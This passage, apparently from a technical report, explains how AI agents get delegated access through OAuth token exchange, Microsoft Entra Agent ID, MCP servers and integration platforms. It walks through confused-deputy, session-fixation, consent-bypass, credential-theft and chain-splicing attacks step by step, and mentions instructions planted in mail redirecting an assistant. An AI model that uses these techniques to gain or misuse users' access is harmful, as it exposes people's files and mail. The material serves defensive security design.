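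The subject token and the new token are only loosely linked. Jones and colleagues treat an exchange as a one-time event that doesn't use up the subject token, so both tokens remain valid afterward. The subject token's expiry time may influence the new token's, but renewing the subject token isn't expected to extend the new one. An authorization server may pass on a revocation, but the standard doesn't require it to.

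For example, suppose the assistant exchanges Alice's token at 9:05 for a file-service token that lasts an hour, and an administrator revokes Alice's original token at 9:10. If the authorization server doesn't pass on the revocation and the file service checks only what is in the token, the assistant can keep reading files until 10:05. The same can happen if Alice withdraws her approval of the assistant. McGuinness therefore recommends shorter lifetimes for delegated tokens than for ordinary ones and, at sensitive services, introspection, in which the service checks with the authorization server that a token is still active. This adds a call to the authorization server, but a service that checks on every request can detect a revocation right away.

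Token lifetimes vary a great deal in the published examples. The token in the main example from Jones and colleagues lasts 60 seconds. A sample response in Auth0's documentation shows 86,400 seconds, or one day, though elsewhere the same page shows an hour. Auth0 also advises services to reuse a token until it expires, because repeated exchanges waste resources and may trigger rate limits. That is sensible for performance, but a revoked assistant with a one-day token could keep its access for up to a day.

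An exchange can also remove protection against token theft. Some access tokens work only if the holder proves it has a particular cryptographic key. During an exchange, Auth0 doesn't check that proof for the old token and relies on the requesting service to have checked it. If the service then presents no key or certificate for the new token, Auth0 issues an ordinary bearer token without reporting an error. The assistant may then call the file service with a token that anyone who copies it can use, even if the user's application used one that required a key.

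### Adding the agent to the consent step

Alice takes no part in the exchange, which happens between the assistant and the authorization server and starts from an existing subject token. She may have approved the chat application without learning that a separate assistant would act for her. Auth0 tells administrators to skip user consent for the services that perform its exchange, because it treats them as the company's own applications.

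In the Internet-Draft *OAuth 2.0 Extension* (draft-oauth-ai-agents-on-behalf-of-user), Senarath and Dissanayaka (2025) proposed naming the agent when the user gives consent. They criticize RFC 8693 for having no built-in way to ask the user about an agent and for not specifying how a client gets the subject token. They change the ordinary sign-in flow, in which the user's browser returns a one-time code to the client, rather than adding to token exchange.

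For Alice, the flow would work as follows:

1. The assistant gives the chat application its identifier and signals that it needs to act for her.
2. The chat application tries the file service, which rejects the call because the token is missing, invalid or too narrow.
3. The chat application sends Alice's browser to the authorization server with the usual parameters and a new one, requested_actor, which contains the assistant's identifier.
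4. The server signs Alice in if necessary and asks her to approve the chat application, the assistant and the scopes.
5. The server returns a code that it has tied to Alice, the chat application and the assistant.
6. The chat application sends back the code with an actor token from the assistant. The server checks that this token belongs to the agent Alice approved, then issues an access token.

The new token must contain an act claim that names the assistant, whereas RFC 8693 lets the server decide whether to include one. A different agent couldn't use the code, because its actor token wouldn't match. If Alice sees the consent screen, she can refuse this assistant and still use the chat application.

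The draft does not require the server to show Alice a consent screen. Senarath and Dissanayaka say that the server "MAY" display one and that it "SHOULD" identify the client, the agent and the scopes. In IETF documents, "MAY" makes something optional, while "SHOULD" allows exceptions for good reason. A server could therefore follow the draft by, for instance, relying on an administrator's earlier approval instead. Alice's consent would still cover scopes rather than a specific task. The sample token in the draft lets an agent read email and write to a calendar for an hour, without specifying which messages or appointments.

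Another weakness of the flow is that the chat application receives the new token. It uses the token to call the file service, then passes the result to the assistant. The assistant proved its identity when the server issued the token, but the sample response contains a bearer token, so the chat application could later use it for calls the assistant never requested. The file service would log those calls as the assistant's.

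The proposal has no official standing. It was an individual submission that no IETF working group had adopted. The first version, which Senarath (2025) wrote alone in May 2025, called the parameter requested_agent and used a separate type of token request. The third and last version, from August 2025, dropped both. The IETF's tracker lists Senarath and Dissanayaka's draft as expired on February 26, 2026, and showed no newer version in late July. They could still revive it, since expiry only means that they didn't update it within six months.

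Others have continued to work on the same gap. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, July 2026) proposes combining evidence of the user's consent with delegation across several services. McGuinness's April draft covers how tokens represent the actor once a server has approved the delegation, and deliberately leaves open how the server should decide whether to approve it. It is an individual draft and will expire on November 1, 2026 unless he renews it. For now, whether Alice sees her assistant's name before it acts for her depends on which authorization server her company uses and how an administrator has configured it.

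## Microsoft's on-behalf-of flow and its version for agents

At a company that uses Microsoft's cloud, the authorization server is Microsoft Entra ID, and services exchange tokens through Microsoft's on-behalf-of flow. According to damienbod (2025), in *ASP.NET Core delegated Microsoft OBO access token management (Entra only)*, the flow works much like part of the OAuth token exchange standard but isn't a standard itself. Microsoft designed it for ordinary web services and later adapted it for AI agents under the name Entra Agent ID.

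### From token A to token B

Suppose Alice uses the chat application to ask her assistant for today's mail summary. The assistant is what Microsoft calls the middle tier, a service that must call a further service to do its work. Here the further service is Microsoft Graph. The flow has five steps:

1. The chat application calls the assistant with token A, whose audience is the assistant.
2. The assistant sends token A to Entra ID, proves its own identity and asks for a token to Graph.
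3. Entra ID validates the assistant's credentials and token A, then issues token B.
4. The assistant calls Graph with token B.
5. Graph returns the messages to the assistant, which sends the summary back to the chat application.

The request in step 2 does the same job as an RFC 8693 exchange, with different parameters:

| Parameter | What the assistant sends | Nearest equivalent in RFC 8693 |
|---|---|---|
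| grant_type | A fixed value ending in "jwt-bearer" | grant_type, with a different fixed value |
| requested_token_use | on_behalf_of | None |
| assertion | Token A | subject_token |
| client_id, plus a secret or a statement signed with a certificate | Proof that it is the assistant | Client authentication, which here also replaces the actor token |
| scope | Mail.Read at Graph | scope and resource together |

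Entra ID accepts token A only if its audience is the application making the request. If the chat application sent the assistant a token meant for Graph, the assistant could not exchange it, and Microsoft says the assistant should reject it. The rule also prevents a dishonest service that has copied Alice's token for the assistant from exchanging it, because the service would have to authenticate as the assistant.

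Microsoft also warns against having the assistant send token B back to the chat application. Doing so gives attackers more chances to intercept the token and prevents the company from enforcing some sign-in rules, such as those that depend on the user's device.

Sign-in rules can interrupt the exchange. If the company requires a second authentication factor for Graph and Alice hasn't provided one, Entra ID returns an error instead of token B. The assistant passes the error to the chat application, which asks Alice for the second factor and gets a new token. This prompt depends on the policy for Graph, not on whether the call the assistant is about to make is unusual.

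### Consent before the exchange

The assistant cannot show Alice a consent prompt during the exchange, so someone must approve its access to Graph beforehand. An administrator can consent or the service can preauthorize the assistant, as with any other client. The assistant's registration can also list the chat application as a known client, so that one prompt at sign-in covers the permissions of both.

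Combined consent uses a scope called .default, which requests consent for all the permissions an application has registered, instead of naming one such as Mail.Read. Alice sees one prompt, but she approves file access and outgoing mail before the assistant needs either. Entra ID rejects requests that mix .default with individual delegated scopes, because .default represents permissions that the application already has consent for.

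Token B carries only these delegated scopes. The assistant may also have application permissions (Microsoft calls them application roles), which apply when it acts as itself, but the on-behalf-of flow doesn't use them. Microsoft says it excludes them to keep users from gaining access to resources they shouldn't have. An assistant that can read every company file as itself therefore doesn't carry that permission into a request it makes for Alice. This resembles Hardy's compiler "switching hats", except that Entra ID keeps the two authorities in separate tokens.

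### Why the user cannot gain access

A service that receives token B should make two checks. It checks the token's scp claim, which lists the delegated scopes, to see whether the application has the right permission. It also checks its own records to see whether the user has the right to perform the action. Microsoft's *Understanding delegated access* illustrates this with a user who also happens to be called Alice and an application that tries to open a file in OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage:

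| File's location | Application has Files.Read for Alice | Application lacks Files.Read for Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's OneDrive | Allowed | Refused |
| Another user's OneDrive | Refused | Refused |

The example ignores shared files, which the real service supports. The general rule follows from the two checks. Let x be a single action, such as reading one file. The application's check passes only if x ∈ G, and the user's check passes only if x ∈ U. The service requires both, so the actions it allows are

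{x : x ∈ U and x ∈ G} = U ∩ G.

Microsoft's *Develop delegated permissions strategy* shows the same overlap in a Venn diagram and calls it the effective permission. Approving more scopes for the assistant cannot give it access to a file that Alice cannot open. Similarly, an administrator might let an application update every user's profile, but that approval applies to the application, and each person using it can still edit only the profiles their own rights allow.

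The rule holds only if the receiving service enforces it, because Entra ID has no record of who may read each file. Suppose a company's custom salary service checks the scp claim but queries the database through its own powerful account. Unless the service also checks Alice's rights, the limit is G rather than U ∩ G, even though the token exchange worked correctly.

Siu and colleagues' salary question shows how this arrangement differs from a shared service account. Suppose a company has 2,000 salary records. Alice may read only her own, while the payroll manager may read them all. The agent has permission to read salaries for users, and the salary service checks both the agent's permission and the user's.

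| Person asking | Records the person may read | Through a shared service account | Through an on-behalf-of token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 2,000 | 1 |
| Payroll manager | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

If A is everything the service account may do, Alice can gain A \ U through the agent, which is everything in A that is not in U, here 1,999 records. With an on-behalf-of token, she gains (U ∩ G) \ U, which is always empty. Even if the agent can write a query for the whole database, the salary service refuses requests for any record but hers.

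WorkOS, which sells authentication software, uses a similar payroll example and also points out that a service account's access stays the same when the company demotes or removes an individual user. Slides from the MCP Dev Summit (2026) call it the confused deputy problem when an agent uses its own credentials for a user's request, because the service authorizes the agent instead of the user. A developer could make the agent filter its answers by user, but would then have to copy the database's access rules into the agent and keep them up to date. Hardy had a similar problem with rules for checking file names.

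On-behalf-of access cannot replace every service account. Microsoft says that delegated access is a poor fit for automation that runs without a signed-in user, and that it may also be a poor fit for jobs such as backups, which involve many users' data.

### Why the assistant still has too much access

The intersection rule stops Alice from gaining authority through the assistant, but it doesn't limit the assistant to what her request needs. When she wants only the morning summary, the assistant still has the excess (U ∩ G) \ T, which includes all her files and the ability to send mail.

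Two features of Microsoft's platform make this excess hard to remove. One is that Graph covers both mail and files, so token B's audience does not separate Alice's inbox from her files. In the earlier token exchange example, mail and files were separate services, and a token for one would not work at the other.

According to Microsoft, when an application gets a delegated token for a service on a user's behalf, the token's scp claim contains all the scopes granted to the application for that service. If the assistant has approval for Mail.Read, Files.Read.All and Mail.Send, requesting only Mail.Read should still produce a token with all three. The sample code in Microsoft's *Authenticate users and acquire tokens for interactive agents* requests .default from Graph, so it doesn't narrow the request to particular scopes.

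A company could create a separate assistant that only summarizes mail and approve it only for Mail.Read. An instruction planted in a message could then no longer make the assistant open files or send mail, but the assistant could still read all 20,000 messages. Microsoft also offers resource-specific consent, which can restrict an application to one instance of a resource, such as a single team. Only some parts of Graph support it, including Teams and chats, and it wouldn't limit the assistant to the 12 messages that Alice wants summarized.

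### Blueprints and agent identities

Entra Agent ID gives each agent an identity without giving it a password or key. Administrators or developers first create an agent identity blueprint, a template for one kind of agent. In an example from Microsoft, a company uses a blueprint called "Sales Assistant Agent" to create separate agent identities for sales in North America, South America and other parts of the business. Each agent identity has its own identifier, so the agents appear separately in logs. An administrator can use the blueprint to disable all of its agents or withdraw a permission from them all.

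The credentials stay with the blueprint. A child has none of its own, so the agent's software must use the blueprint's credentials to get tokens for it. Microsoft describes an on-behalf-of flow that takes two input tokens:

1. Alice signs in to the chat application, which gets a token called Tc in her name. Its audience is the assistant's blueprint.
2. The chat application sends Tc to the assistant's software.
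3. The software authenticates with the blueprint's credentials and names the child that will act. Entra ID returns a second token, T1.
4. The software makes the on-behalf-of request as the child. It sends Tc to identify Alice and T1 to authenticate the child.
5. Entra ID checks both tokens and issues the token for Graph.

In the ordinary flow, the audience of the user's token must be the application that makes the exchange. In the agent flow, the audience of Tc is the blueprint, but the child makes the exchange. Entra ID therefore checks that the blueprint obtained T1 and that the subject of T1 is the child making the request. If the audience of Tc is some other service, such as Graph, the exchange fails.

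None of these documented checks ties Tc to a particular child. Suppose two children of the same blueprint have different permissions, one for reading mail and the other for reading files. After the software receives Alice's token, it chooses which child will act, and that choice determines G. If it chooses the wrong child, her request could get permissions intended for a different agent, although the request still could not exceed her own rights.

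### Permissions inherited from the blueprint

Children can have permissions of their own and can also inherit them. Compass Security, a security firm that tested Entra Agent ID in 2026, found that an inherited permission takes effect only under two conditions. The blueprint must mark the permission as inheritable, and someone must have consented to it for the blueprint principal, which represents the blueprint inside one organization. If I is the set of inheritable permissions, C the set with consent and D the child's direct permissions, the child's approved permissions are

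G = D ∪ (I ∩ C).

Suppose a blueprint marks Mail.Read and Mail.Send as inheritable, and an administrator has consented only to Mail.Read. Every child can then read mail for its users. If the administrator later consents to Mail.Send because one sales team needs it, the other teams' agents get it too. A blueprint can also make all of a service's permissions inheritable, so its children get any that an administrator consents to. Compass Security found that the list of a child's own permissions omits inherited ones, so an administrator reviewing it could miss most of what the agent can do.

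Inheritance matters more because users cannot grant consent to a child interactively. Microsoft says trying to do so produces an error, and it instructs developers to set up inheritable permissions on the blueprint and have an administrator consent to them. Microsoft added this restriction to its documentation recently, in August according to Entra Diff's *Agent On Behalf Of Oauth Flow* (2026), an AI-written summary of changes to the documentation. On another page, however, Microsoft contradicts the restriction by instructing developers to send users a consent link containing the child's identifier.

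Alice may still see a prompt when the chat application asks to call the assistant. But under the August rule, she cannot approve or refuse the particular child that will read her mail, because the company has decided that for her, possibly before it created the child.

### Background work and agents with their own accounts

A child can keep acting for Alice after she has closed the chat application. Microsoft lets it use a refresh token for background work, along with a T1 token but without a new Tc. Alice can therefore ask for a report that takes all night, but the assistant's access can outlast the request because a refresh token doesn't expire when the report is finished. Microsoft describes refresh tokens as long-lived and says that any delegated permission implicitly includes permission for continued access, although an application must still ask for it.

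An administrator can revoke a refresh token, but according to Microsoft's glossary, access tokens cannot be revoked. An access token issued just before the revocation may therefore keep working until it expires. In the sample response for the ordinary flow, the access token lasts 3,269 seconds, or about 54 minutes.

Microsoft has a separate flow for an agent with its own user account. According to Microsoft's *Agent 365 Identity*, such an agent can have a mailbox, file storage and a place in the company's organizational chart. Its software gets T1, uses it to get another token, T2, for the agent identity, and then uses both tokens to request access in the name of the agent's account. The flow doesn't use a human user's token, even though Microsoft's sample request also contains the value on_behalf_of.

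That value can mislead someone reading the request, because the "user" in this flow is the agent's account. The effective authority is that account's rights combined with the agent's approved permissions. If the payroll manager shares the salary file with the agent's account, the agent can open the file when Alice asks about salaries, whatever her own rights are. A shared agent account therefore recreates the service account problem, even though the token's subject is labeled as a user.

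### Delegation under another name

Microsoft's documentation uses both "delegation" and "impersonation" for these flows. The tokens show that the agent is not impersonating the user, although *Agent 365 Identity* says an agent performs actions "as if the user is performing them".

Microsoft publishes a sample token B from 2017, before it had a special flow for agents. Decoded and shortened, with simplified names, its main claims are:

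```json
{
  "aud": "microsoft-graph",
  "oid": "user-id",
  "appid": "middle-tier-app-id",
  "scp": "User.Read"
}
```

The oid claim identifies the user, while appid identifies the application that requested the token. The agent version keeps this structure. Vasilevitzky and Elkabas, writing for the security company Semperis, ran the full flow and decoded the result. The user's name and identifier appeared in the final token, and appid identified the child agent. Microsoft's own description of agent tokens adds a claim called xms_act_fct, in which the value 11 marks the actor as an agent identity. Alice's token would look roughly like this:

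```json
{
  "aud": "microsoft-graph",
  "idtyp": "user",
  "oid": "alice",
  "appid": "assistant",
  "scp": "Mail.Read Files.Read.All Mail.Send",
  "xms_act_fct": "11"
}
```

This is delegation as RFC 8693 defines it, because a service can distinguish Alice from the assistant. The token lacks the standard's act claim, so software that checks only for that claim would miss the assistant. A service that supports Microsoft's format can log both identities or apply a separate rule to the assistant. Microsoft says services may use appid in authorization decisions.

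Much of the confusion comes from Microsoft using "impersonation" for other relationships. The blueprint impersonates the child to get T1, and in the separate flow the child impersonates its own user account. Neither use means that the assistant acts under Alice's name alone. One Microsoft page calls the blueprint the acting entity when an agent works for a user, but the token that Vasilevitzky and Elkabas decoded names the child.

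McGuinness objected to relying on a client identifier because many agents might share one. Giving each agent its own identity also addresses this objection, but only if the company creates a separate child identity for each agent. Microsoft advises services to log the parent blueprint's identifier but not to base access on it, because a rule that admits the blueprint would admit all its children.

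The documented claims also lack the nested list of actors that RFC 8693 allows. Suppose the assistant calls an ordinary search service, which makes another on-behalf-of exchange to reach Graph. In the new token, appid would identify the search service. Microsoft says ordinary services carry forward information about the subject's type, but the subject here is Alice, a person. The token Graph receives might therefore not show that an agent started the request.

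### If someone steals the blueprint's credentials

Keeping credentials in one place makes them easier to manage, but a thief who gets them can reach more than one agent. Compass Security warns that such a compromise may affect every child of the blueprint. What the thief can do depends on how those children get access:

| Access the agent has | What the thief needs besides the blueprint's credentials | What becomes exposed |
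|---|---|---|
| Its own application permissions | Nothing more | Everything those permissions cover |
| Its own user account | The account's name and an existing grant to the agent | The account's mail and files, within the agent's scopes |
| On behalf of Alice | A valid Tc from Alice, or a refresh token the agent holds for her | U ∩ G for Alice |

The last row shows an advantage of the on-behalf-of flow. The blueprint's credentials prove which agent is calling but not that Alice has signed in, so a thief who has copied only those credentials cannot open her mailbox through this flow. Someone who takes over the agent's server can do more, because users' tokens arrive there and the software may store refresh tokens for background work. Compass Security recommends delegated permissions over application permissions where possible.

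An administrator has to disable the blueprint or replace its credentials, not just disable the affected children. In Compass Security's tests, a blueprint could always create new children, even when the administrator's portal did not show the permission to do so. Each new child inherits the permissions that meet the two conditions.

That is harder when another company owns the blueprint. A software vendor can keep one blueprint in its own organization and let customers add it to theirs. Each customer gets separate agent identities, but the vendor holds the credentials. Compass Security showed that anyone with those credentials can authenticate in a customer's organization, create an agent there and use the permissions the agent inherits. One leak at the vendor could expose several customers, and none of them could replace the stolen credentials themselves.

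Microsoft advises against using client secrets for blueprints in production. It prefers managed identities, whose credentials its platform stores and rotates automatically. Companies also need to control who can add new credentials to a blueprint. Compass Security found that the blueprint's owners and anyone with the Agent ID Administrator or AI Administrator role could add them, so an attacker who takes over one of those accounts can add a credential instead of stealing an existing one.

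## Intermediaries that misuse tokens

Several services may handle Alice's tokens between her request and her files. They include the chat application, servers that offer tools to agents, proxies, and platforms that store tokens so agent developers don't have to. Any of them can mistakenly use her authority for somebody else, even if nobody has stolen a credential and the language model does what she asked. In most of these cases, the service can verify that a token or approval is genuine but can't tell whom it was meant to benefit.

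### Forwarded tokens

Much of this software uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP). An MCP client in the agent's software calls an MCP server, which offers tools such as file search and acts as an OAuth resource server. The files are often stored in another service, and the MCP server then acts as a client of that service.

According to the Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices*, token passthrough combines two mistakes: accepting a token meant for another service and forwarding it unchanged. Each mistake makes a different component the confused deputy.

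Suppose Mallory runs a calendar service that Alice uses, so Mallory receives calendar tokens issued in Alice's name. Mallory sends one to the file-search server. If that server checks only that the token is genuine, it returns Alice's files. The server is the deputy, and it has used its access to those files for Mallory.

When the file-search server forwards a token, the file store can become the confused deputy. It may rely on the file-search server to have validated the token, or treat the request as coming from that server itself. Suppose the file store doesn't check requests from the file-search server for bulk downloads, because that server is supposed to detect them. Someone who steals Alice's token can then send it through the server and download everything she can read.

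Forwarding tokens also makes the logs less reliable. The file store may record an identity other than that of the server that sent the request. The file-search server may be unable to tell its clients apart, because it may not be able to read a token from another service's authorization server.

The July 28, 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) addresses both mistakes. Under the revision, a server may accept only tokens that are valid for its own resources and "MUST NOT accept or transit any other tokens". MCP's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) states that a server calling the file store needs a separate token from the file store's own authorization server. Microsoft's on-behalf-of flow has a similar safeguard, since a service can exchange only a token that names it as the audience. The Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that hosts MCP, says the July changes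 introduce no fundamentally new authorization concepts.

A server can follow this rule and still be a confused deputy. The rule requires a separate token for the file store but doesn't require that token to be issued in the user's name. The server could use a service account that can read every employee's files, which would recreate the problem with the salary records.

Authorization is also optional in MCP. A server that runs on Alice's computer and communicates through standard input and output should take its credentials from its environment instead of using the OAuth flow. Those credentials are ambient authority, like the license on Hardy's compiler, and any program that can call the server can benefit from them without presenting a token.

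### Handles for stored work

An MCP server can also mix up its users even when every token is correct. The current protocol has no sessions, so a server that needs to keep state between requests creates a handle, such as a shopping cart number, which the agent sends back as an ordinary tool argument.

Suppose Mallory has her own account on a purchasing server and learns Alice's cart number. She calls the server with that number and her own valid token. If the server looks up the cart without checking who owns it, Mallory can change Alice's order. The server is the deputy, and it misuses its access to every user's cart.

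The Model Context Protocol forbids servers from treating possession of a handle as authentication. It recommends storing each item under both the handle and the user's identifier, which the server takes from the verified token. If Mallory then sent Alice's cart number, the server would look for it among Mallory's carts and find nothing.

An unguessable handle could in principle work as a capability that both names the cart and authorizes its use. MCP handles are poorly suited to this because they appear in tool results and arguments, so they pass through the model's context and may end up in logs that other people could read.

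### One client identity for many clients

MCP's example of a confused deputy is a proxy, a server that connects many MCP clients to a service run by another company. Suppose a file-storage company requires outside applications to register by hand. The proxy registers once and uses the same client identifier for all its clients, but it lets new MCP clients register with it automatically. The storage company's authorization server stores a cookie in each user's browser recording that the user has approved the proxy.

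With these arrangements, Mallory can get access to Alice's files as follows:

1. Alice connects her assistant through the proxy. The storage company asks her to approve the proxy, she agrees, and her browser stores the consent cookie.
2. Mallory registers her own client with the proxy and gives an address she controls as the place to send authorization codes.
3. She sends Alice a link that starts the sign-in process for this client, and Alice clicks it.
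4. The storage company's authorization server recognizes the proxy's identifier and the cookie. It skips the consent screen and sends a code to the proxy.
5. The proxy trades the code for a token to Alice's files. It then issues its own code for Mallory's client and sends it to Mallory's address.
6. Mallory trades that code for a token to the proxy, which now gives her access to Alice's files.

The proxy is the deputy here because it uses Alice's approval of the proxy for a client she never approved, which gives Mallory access to her files. The storage company's server has followed its own rules, since Alice did approve the proxy and the server cannot identify the client behind it. Audience checks don't prevent this, because every token goes to the service it was issued for.

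To close this gap, the proxy must ask Alice to approve each new client before it sends her browser to the storage company. The Model Context Protocol requires the proxy to keep a list of the clients that each user has approved. Its consent page must name the client, the permissions it wants and the address that will receive the result. The proxy must also check that this address exactly matches the registered one.

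During sign-in, the proxy stores a random value in the browser and checks it when the browser returns from the storage company. The proxy must not store this value until Alice has approved the client. If it stores the value earlier, an attacker can craft a request that bypasses the consent page and still passes the check.

The July revision deprecates automatic registration and keeps it only for compatibility with older systems. Under the preferred replacement, a client's identifier is a web address where the client publishes its name and return addresses. The authorization server can then show the user the host name of the return address or accept only clients from trusted domains. MCP's consent requirement mentions automatically registered clients, but the reason behind it applies to any client whose identity the proxy hides from the storage company.

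The replacement can create another confused deputy, because the authorization server fetches a web address that an unknown client supplied. If Mallory gives it an address inside the company's network, the server may fetch a page that she couldn't reach from outside. MCP clients face the same risk when they follow addresses from a malicious server. Some internal addresses in cloud systems return credentials. The guidance recommends blocking private network addresses, including when an ordinary address redirects to one.

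### Connections held by integration platforms

Agent developers often leave token storage to an integration platform. *Back to the Future*, a 2025 talk at the Black Hat security conference by Luo, Wang and colleagues, examined what they call the token manager, the part of these platforms that handles sign-in to each tool and keeps the resulting tokens. The agent receives a connection identifier, which isn't secret, and uses it together with the developer's API key. The token manager then either gives the agent the token or makes the call for it.

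Each connection belongs to one tool, one agent and one user:

connection = (tool, agent, user)

A token that Alice approved to give her assistant access to her files should stay within the connection between her, the assistant and the files. Luo and colleagues found four ways in which a token, or the authorization code exchanged for one, could reach the wrong party, and they counted 16 vulnerable instances across seven products.

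| Attack | What goes wrong | Who gains | Fix | Instances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session fixation | Alice's token goes into another user's connection | Another user of the same agent | Check that the same user starts and finishes sign-in | 5 |
| Open redirect | The platform sends Alice's code to an address the attacker chose | Another user of the same agent | Allow only exact, registered addresses | 2 |
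| Client ID confusion | Alice's approval of one agent also covers another | The developer of a malicious agent | Give each agent its own client identifier | 3 |
| Cross-agent account takeover | The platform sends a code from one tool's sign-in to another tool's server | The developer of a malicious agent | Give each tool in each agent its own return address | 6 |

Session fixation is possible because the platform splits the role of OAuth client between the agent and a token manager. Mallory starts connecting her own account on the agent to a file service, but sends the sign-in link to Alice. Alice completes the sign-in, and the token manager stores her token in Mallory's connection. In ordinary OAuth, the client would detect that a different browser session had finished the process. Here only the agent can identify the signed-in user, but the browser returns to the token manager.

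To fix this, the token manager sends the browser to the agent's server after sign-in. The agent's server checks who is signed in and reports that user's identifier to the token manager, which compares it with that of the connection's owner. Developers therefore have to do some of the OAuth work they had hoped to leave to the platform.

This works in a web application, but a browser cannot easily return to an agent inside a messaging app. Microsoft's Copilot Studio instead has the user copy a PIN from the browser into the chat. Luo and colleagues also describe an extra consent screen, which they consider weaker. In the long term, they want messaging apps to support the return step directly, so that the check doesn't depend on the user spotting a trick.

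Implementing the fix carelessly allows the open redirect attack. If Mallory can change where the token manager sends the browser, Alice's authorization code goes to Mallory instead of the agent. Both instances were in Microsoft's credential manager, which Power Automate and Azure Logic Apps use. Microsoft has fixed them.

Client ID confusion is the proxy problem in a different setting. A platform offers a ready-made connection to a popular tool and uses one client identifier for every agent that connects through it. Once Alice has approved that identifier for her assistant, the tool may approve Mallory's agent without asking Alice. Luo and colleagues would allow a shared identifier only for the platform's own agents.

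The cross-agent account takeover worked in Copilot Studio against an agent that accepted sign-ins only from the victim's own company. An attacker could build another agent on the same platform and configure it to use a token server they controlled. If the victim clicked a prepared link, the platform sent that server a code meant for the victim's agent. The attacker could use the code to sign in to the victim's agent as the victim, with access to its data and tools. Microsoft rated the flaw "important" and fixed it.

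A separate return address for each tool in each agent lets the platform identify where a code came from. MCP clients can use a different check against a similar attack, in which a malicious authorization server tries to obtain a code that an honest one issued. Under the July revision, the client records which authorization server it is using and compares it with the issuer named in the response. If the server has advertised support for this check but omits its name, the client must reject the response. If the server has not advertised support and omits its name, the client proceeds without the check. A later revision of the Model Context Protocol is expected to require all authorization servers to include the name.

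Luo and colleagues use "confused deputy" only for the cross-agent and cross-tool attacks, but session fixation also meets Gallo's four conditions when the token manager makes the calls itself. Mallory isn't allowed to read Alice's files but the token manager is, so Mallory sends it a request and it reads them for her. The open redirect is closer to theft, because Mallory gets a code and uses it herself.

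By the time of the talk, vendors had fixed eight of the 16 instances. The other eight included three in a popular tool-calling product, and one vendor was still working on a fix. The products tested were a selected group, so the results don't show how common the flaws are across the industry.

### Recombining two delegation chains

When agents call other agents, the nested `act` claims that record who acted for whom can also be wrong. In February 2026, Chiradeep Chhaya warned the IETF's OAuth working group that an agent could combine steps from two real delegation chains into one that never happened. The accompanying paper, *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)*, calls this chain splicing.

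The attack works because the authorization server validates the subject token and the actor token separately, and the standard doesn't require it to verify that they come from the same chain of requests.

Suppose a company has two legitimate chains:

- Alice → assistant → document search
- Bob → payroll agent → review agent

The review agent checks requests for salary data. Mallory has taken over the assistant's server, so she has a token that names Alice as the subject and the assistant as the actor. She also obtains a token that identifies the review agent and submits the two together. The result contains:

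```json
{
  "sub": "alice",
  "act": {
    "sub": "review-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "assistant"
    }
  }
}
```

The authorization server signed this token, and every name in it is real. But the token records that the assistant passed Alice's request to the review agent, and that never happened. The authorization server is the confused deputy here because it used its signing authority to certify Mallory's false history.

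Mallory needs more than the ordinary access of one compromised agent. Chhaya says an actor credential is straightforward to get because any agent can authenticate as itself, but doing so gives the assistant a token only in its own name. To get a token that names the review agent, Mallory has to copy that agent's token, perhaps from shared logs, or get the agent to cooperate.

Mallory also needs an authorization server that accepts a separate actor token. Auth0 takes the actor's name from the service that authenticates for the exchange, and Microsoft's flow names the authenticated application. Under either design, Mallory could add the assistant, but she could add the review agent only if she also had credentials to authenticate as it. Chhaya worked from the text of the standard, with help from two AI systems, and describes no test on a deployed server.

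The false history doesn't expand Alice's rights, so any access must still fall within U. RFC 8693 treats earlier actors as informational, so whether Mallory gains anything else depends on how services use the history.

Suppose the file service departs from the standard and lets the assistant open salary files only if the review agent appears earlier in the chain. Mallory can make one more exchange with the assistant as the actor, which makes the assistant the current actor and puts the review agent just before it. If Alice has access to the salary files, the service then opens them even though no review took place.

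Mallory can also benefit if the service trusts the review agent as the current actor, which the standard allows. For example, the service might let the review agent read files for Alice that the assistant can't read. Mallory then needs only the first spliced token. In one of Chhaya's examples, an agent built to write radiology reports gains access this way to an oncologist's patient records. The authorization server could prevent this by checking whether the new actor may act for that user, either through its own policy or through a may_act claim in the user's token.

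Chhaya anticipates the objection that the history is only informational and replies that companies will use it anyway. Auditors rely on logs to decide who was responsible, and rules may depend on whether a person took part or how many agents handled a request. Chhaya doesn't identify a service that grants access based on this history. Still, a false log entry could cause harm by itself because an investigator might blame the team that runs the review agent.

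### Replies from the OAuth working group

Ayesha Dissanayaka, a co-author of the draft that would add the agent to the consent step, agreed that there was a gap. She suggested requiring the audience of the subject token to match the subject of the actor token:

aud(subject token) = sub(actor token)

In the example, Alice's token has the assistant as its audience, while the actor token names the review agent. The names differ, so the authorization server would refuse the exchange. Dissanayaka didn't want to require a complete list of agents at the start, because an agent may discover which others it needs only as it works. She suggested that the agent request a new token before each handover, when the authorization server could check its policy or ask the user.

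Chhaya supported the comparison but pointed out several ways around it. The assistant could ask the authorization server for a token with the review agent as its audience. If the server issued it without checking whether that handover was allowed, Mallory would get the same result one step earlier. The comparison would also be weaker for a token with several audiences and useless for one with none. It could reject legitimate requests when a large service runs many copies of an agent under different names. Chhaya therefore recommended combining the comparison with may_act or an equivalent policy. The combination would add a call to the authorization server at every handover, and an outage there would stop agents from delegating to one another.

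Jeff Lombardo, a security specialist at Amazon Web Services, was less convinced that the standard needed new requirements. In a March 2026 message quoted by Chhaya (2026), he wrote that each authorization server should assess the risk itself and decide whether to accept an exchange. He doubted that one rule could suit every deployment, especially when agents choose their route as they go, but agreed that the security guidance should be expanded. He noted that a record of every actor reveals past interactions, which some operators may not want to disclose.

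Lombardo rejected Chhaya's comparison of chain splicing to CVE-2025-55241, a serious flaw in Microsoft Entra ID. Lombardo said the flaw arose because a service accepted unsigned tokens and failed to check which organization they came from. Chhaya conceded that the link was weaker than first presented.

Chhaya then made a narrower request, that the specifications name these attacks so developers would know to consider them. To Chhaya's knowledge, no mainstream authorization server checked whether a delegation chain was genuine. Dissanayaka and Lombardo had both suggested covering the subject in Dissanayaka's draft, but that draft had expired before Lombardo's message.

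### The Actor Profile and the Identity Assertion Authorization Grant

Other proposals at the IETF deal with parts of these problems. The OAuth Actor Profile, McGuinness's proposal for naming actors consistently, covers access tokens, the signed grants that clients exchange for them, and transaction tokens, which services use for calls inside their own systems. An actor entry for Alice's assistant might look like this:

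```json
"act": {
  "iss": "company-sign-in",
  "sub": "assistant",
  "sub_profile": "ai_agent"
}
```

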